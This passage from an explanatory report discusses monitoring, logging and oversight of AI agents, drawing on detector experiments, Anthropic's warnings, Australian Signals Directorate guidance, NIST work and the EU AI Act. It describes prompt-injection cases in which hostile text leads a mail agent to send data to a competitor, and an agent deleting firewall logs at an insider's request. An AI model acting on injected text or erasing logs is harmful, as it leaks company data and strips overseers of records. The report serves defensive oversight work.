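All the trained detectors in the experiment classified sessions that had already finished, so even a perfect detector would have flagged a theft only after the data had left. A later review can still help the company limit the damage by replacing stolen keys, restoring a deleted database or finding other sessions that used the same hostile server, but the company can't get a stolen document back.

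A check that blocks calls must be quick and rarely wrong. Checking the account suits this well, because a proxy can refuse any upload whose key isn't one of the company's, without a model judging whether the upload looks suspicious. A statistical detector is less suitable. If XGBoost could run in time to stop a session, it would interrupt about one harmless session in 26. It is more useful for choosing which sessions a person should examine, or for pausing an agent before an action that can't be undone.

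Anthropic prefers to inspect tool results live because, it warns, the log of a successful attack shows only an authorized call. This warning is slightly too strong in general, since recording the account would have exposed the upload in the example above.

Anthropic's warning applies fully when the agent uses the right account. If hostile text persuades the mail agent to send the order table to a competitor, the call comes from the employee's mailbox through the approved mail service. The record would include the recipient, but the company may have no list of allowed recipients to compare it with. The kernel log would show little more than a normal connection. The best chance of stopping this is to check the address before the email goes out, either against a fixed list or by having a person review it.

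### What official guidance asks for

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the most detailed official guidance on these questions. The directorate's cyber security center wrote it with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and published it in May. It recommends that organizations

- log each agent's use of tools, and the results, in a form people can read
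- keep a unified log of exchanges between agents
- give agents no write access to logs, and have a person review any request to delete them
- give each agent its own cryptographic identity, and refuse access to agents that aren't in a trusted registry

The rule on deletion addresses one of the guidance's own examples, in which an insider asks an agent that installs security updates to also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does so because its permissions allow it. In another example, an attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a purchasing agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step. Anthropic describes much the same problem.

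The agencies admit that agent logs are large, repetitive and hard to interpret, but they give little guidance on what to leave out. They also advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, though many companies already use them for much more than this. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) adds in a July follow-up that organizations may need live monitoring, alerts and a way to halt an agent during a task.

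NIST is still developing its advice. The paper by Booth and colleagues was a draft that asked for comments in February 2026, and it drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a November talk by Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST plans to demonstrate how existing identity standards can work for agents inside companies. Its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments but no practice guide yet. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.)

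Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 26, also published by the Commission, requires organizations that use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on personal data, provides otherwise. Article 19, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, sets the same minimum for the companies that provide the systems.

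These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment published in July postponed the first deadline from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that certain other EU laws regulate

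Most coding agents and office assistants probably won't count as high-risk, but an agent that scores job applicants would. Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. For other high-risk systems, it doesn't explicitly require logs to record which account received an upload, or to be protected against later changes.
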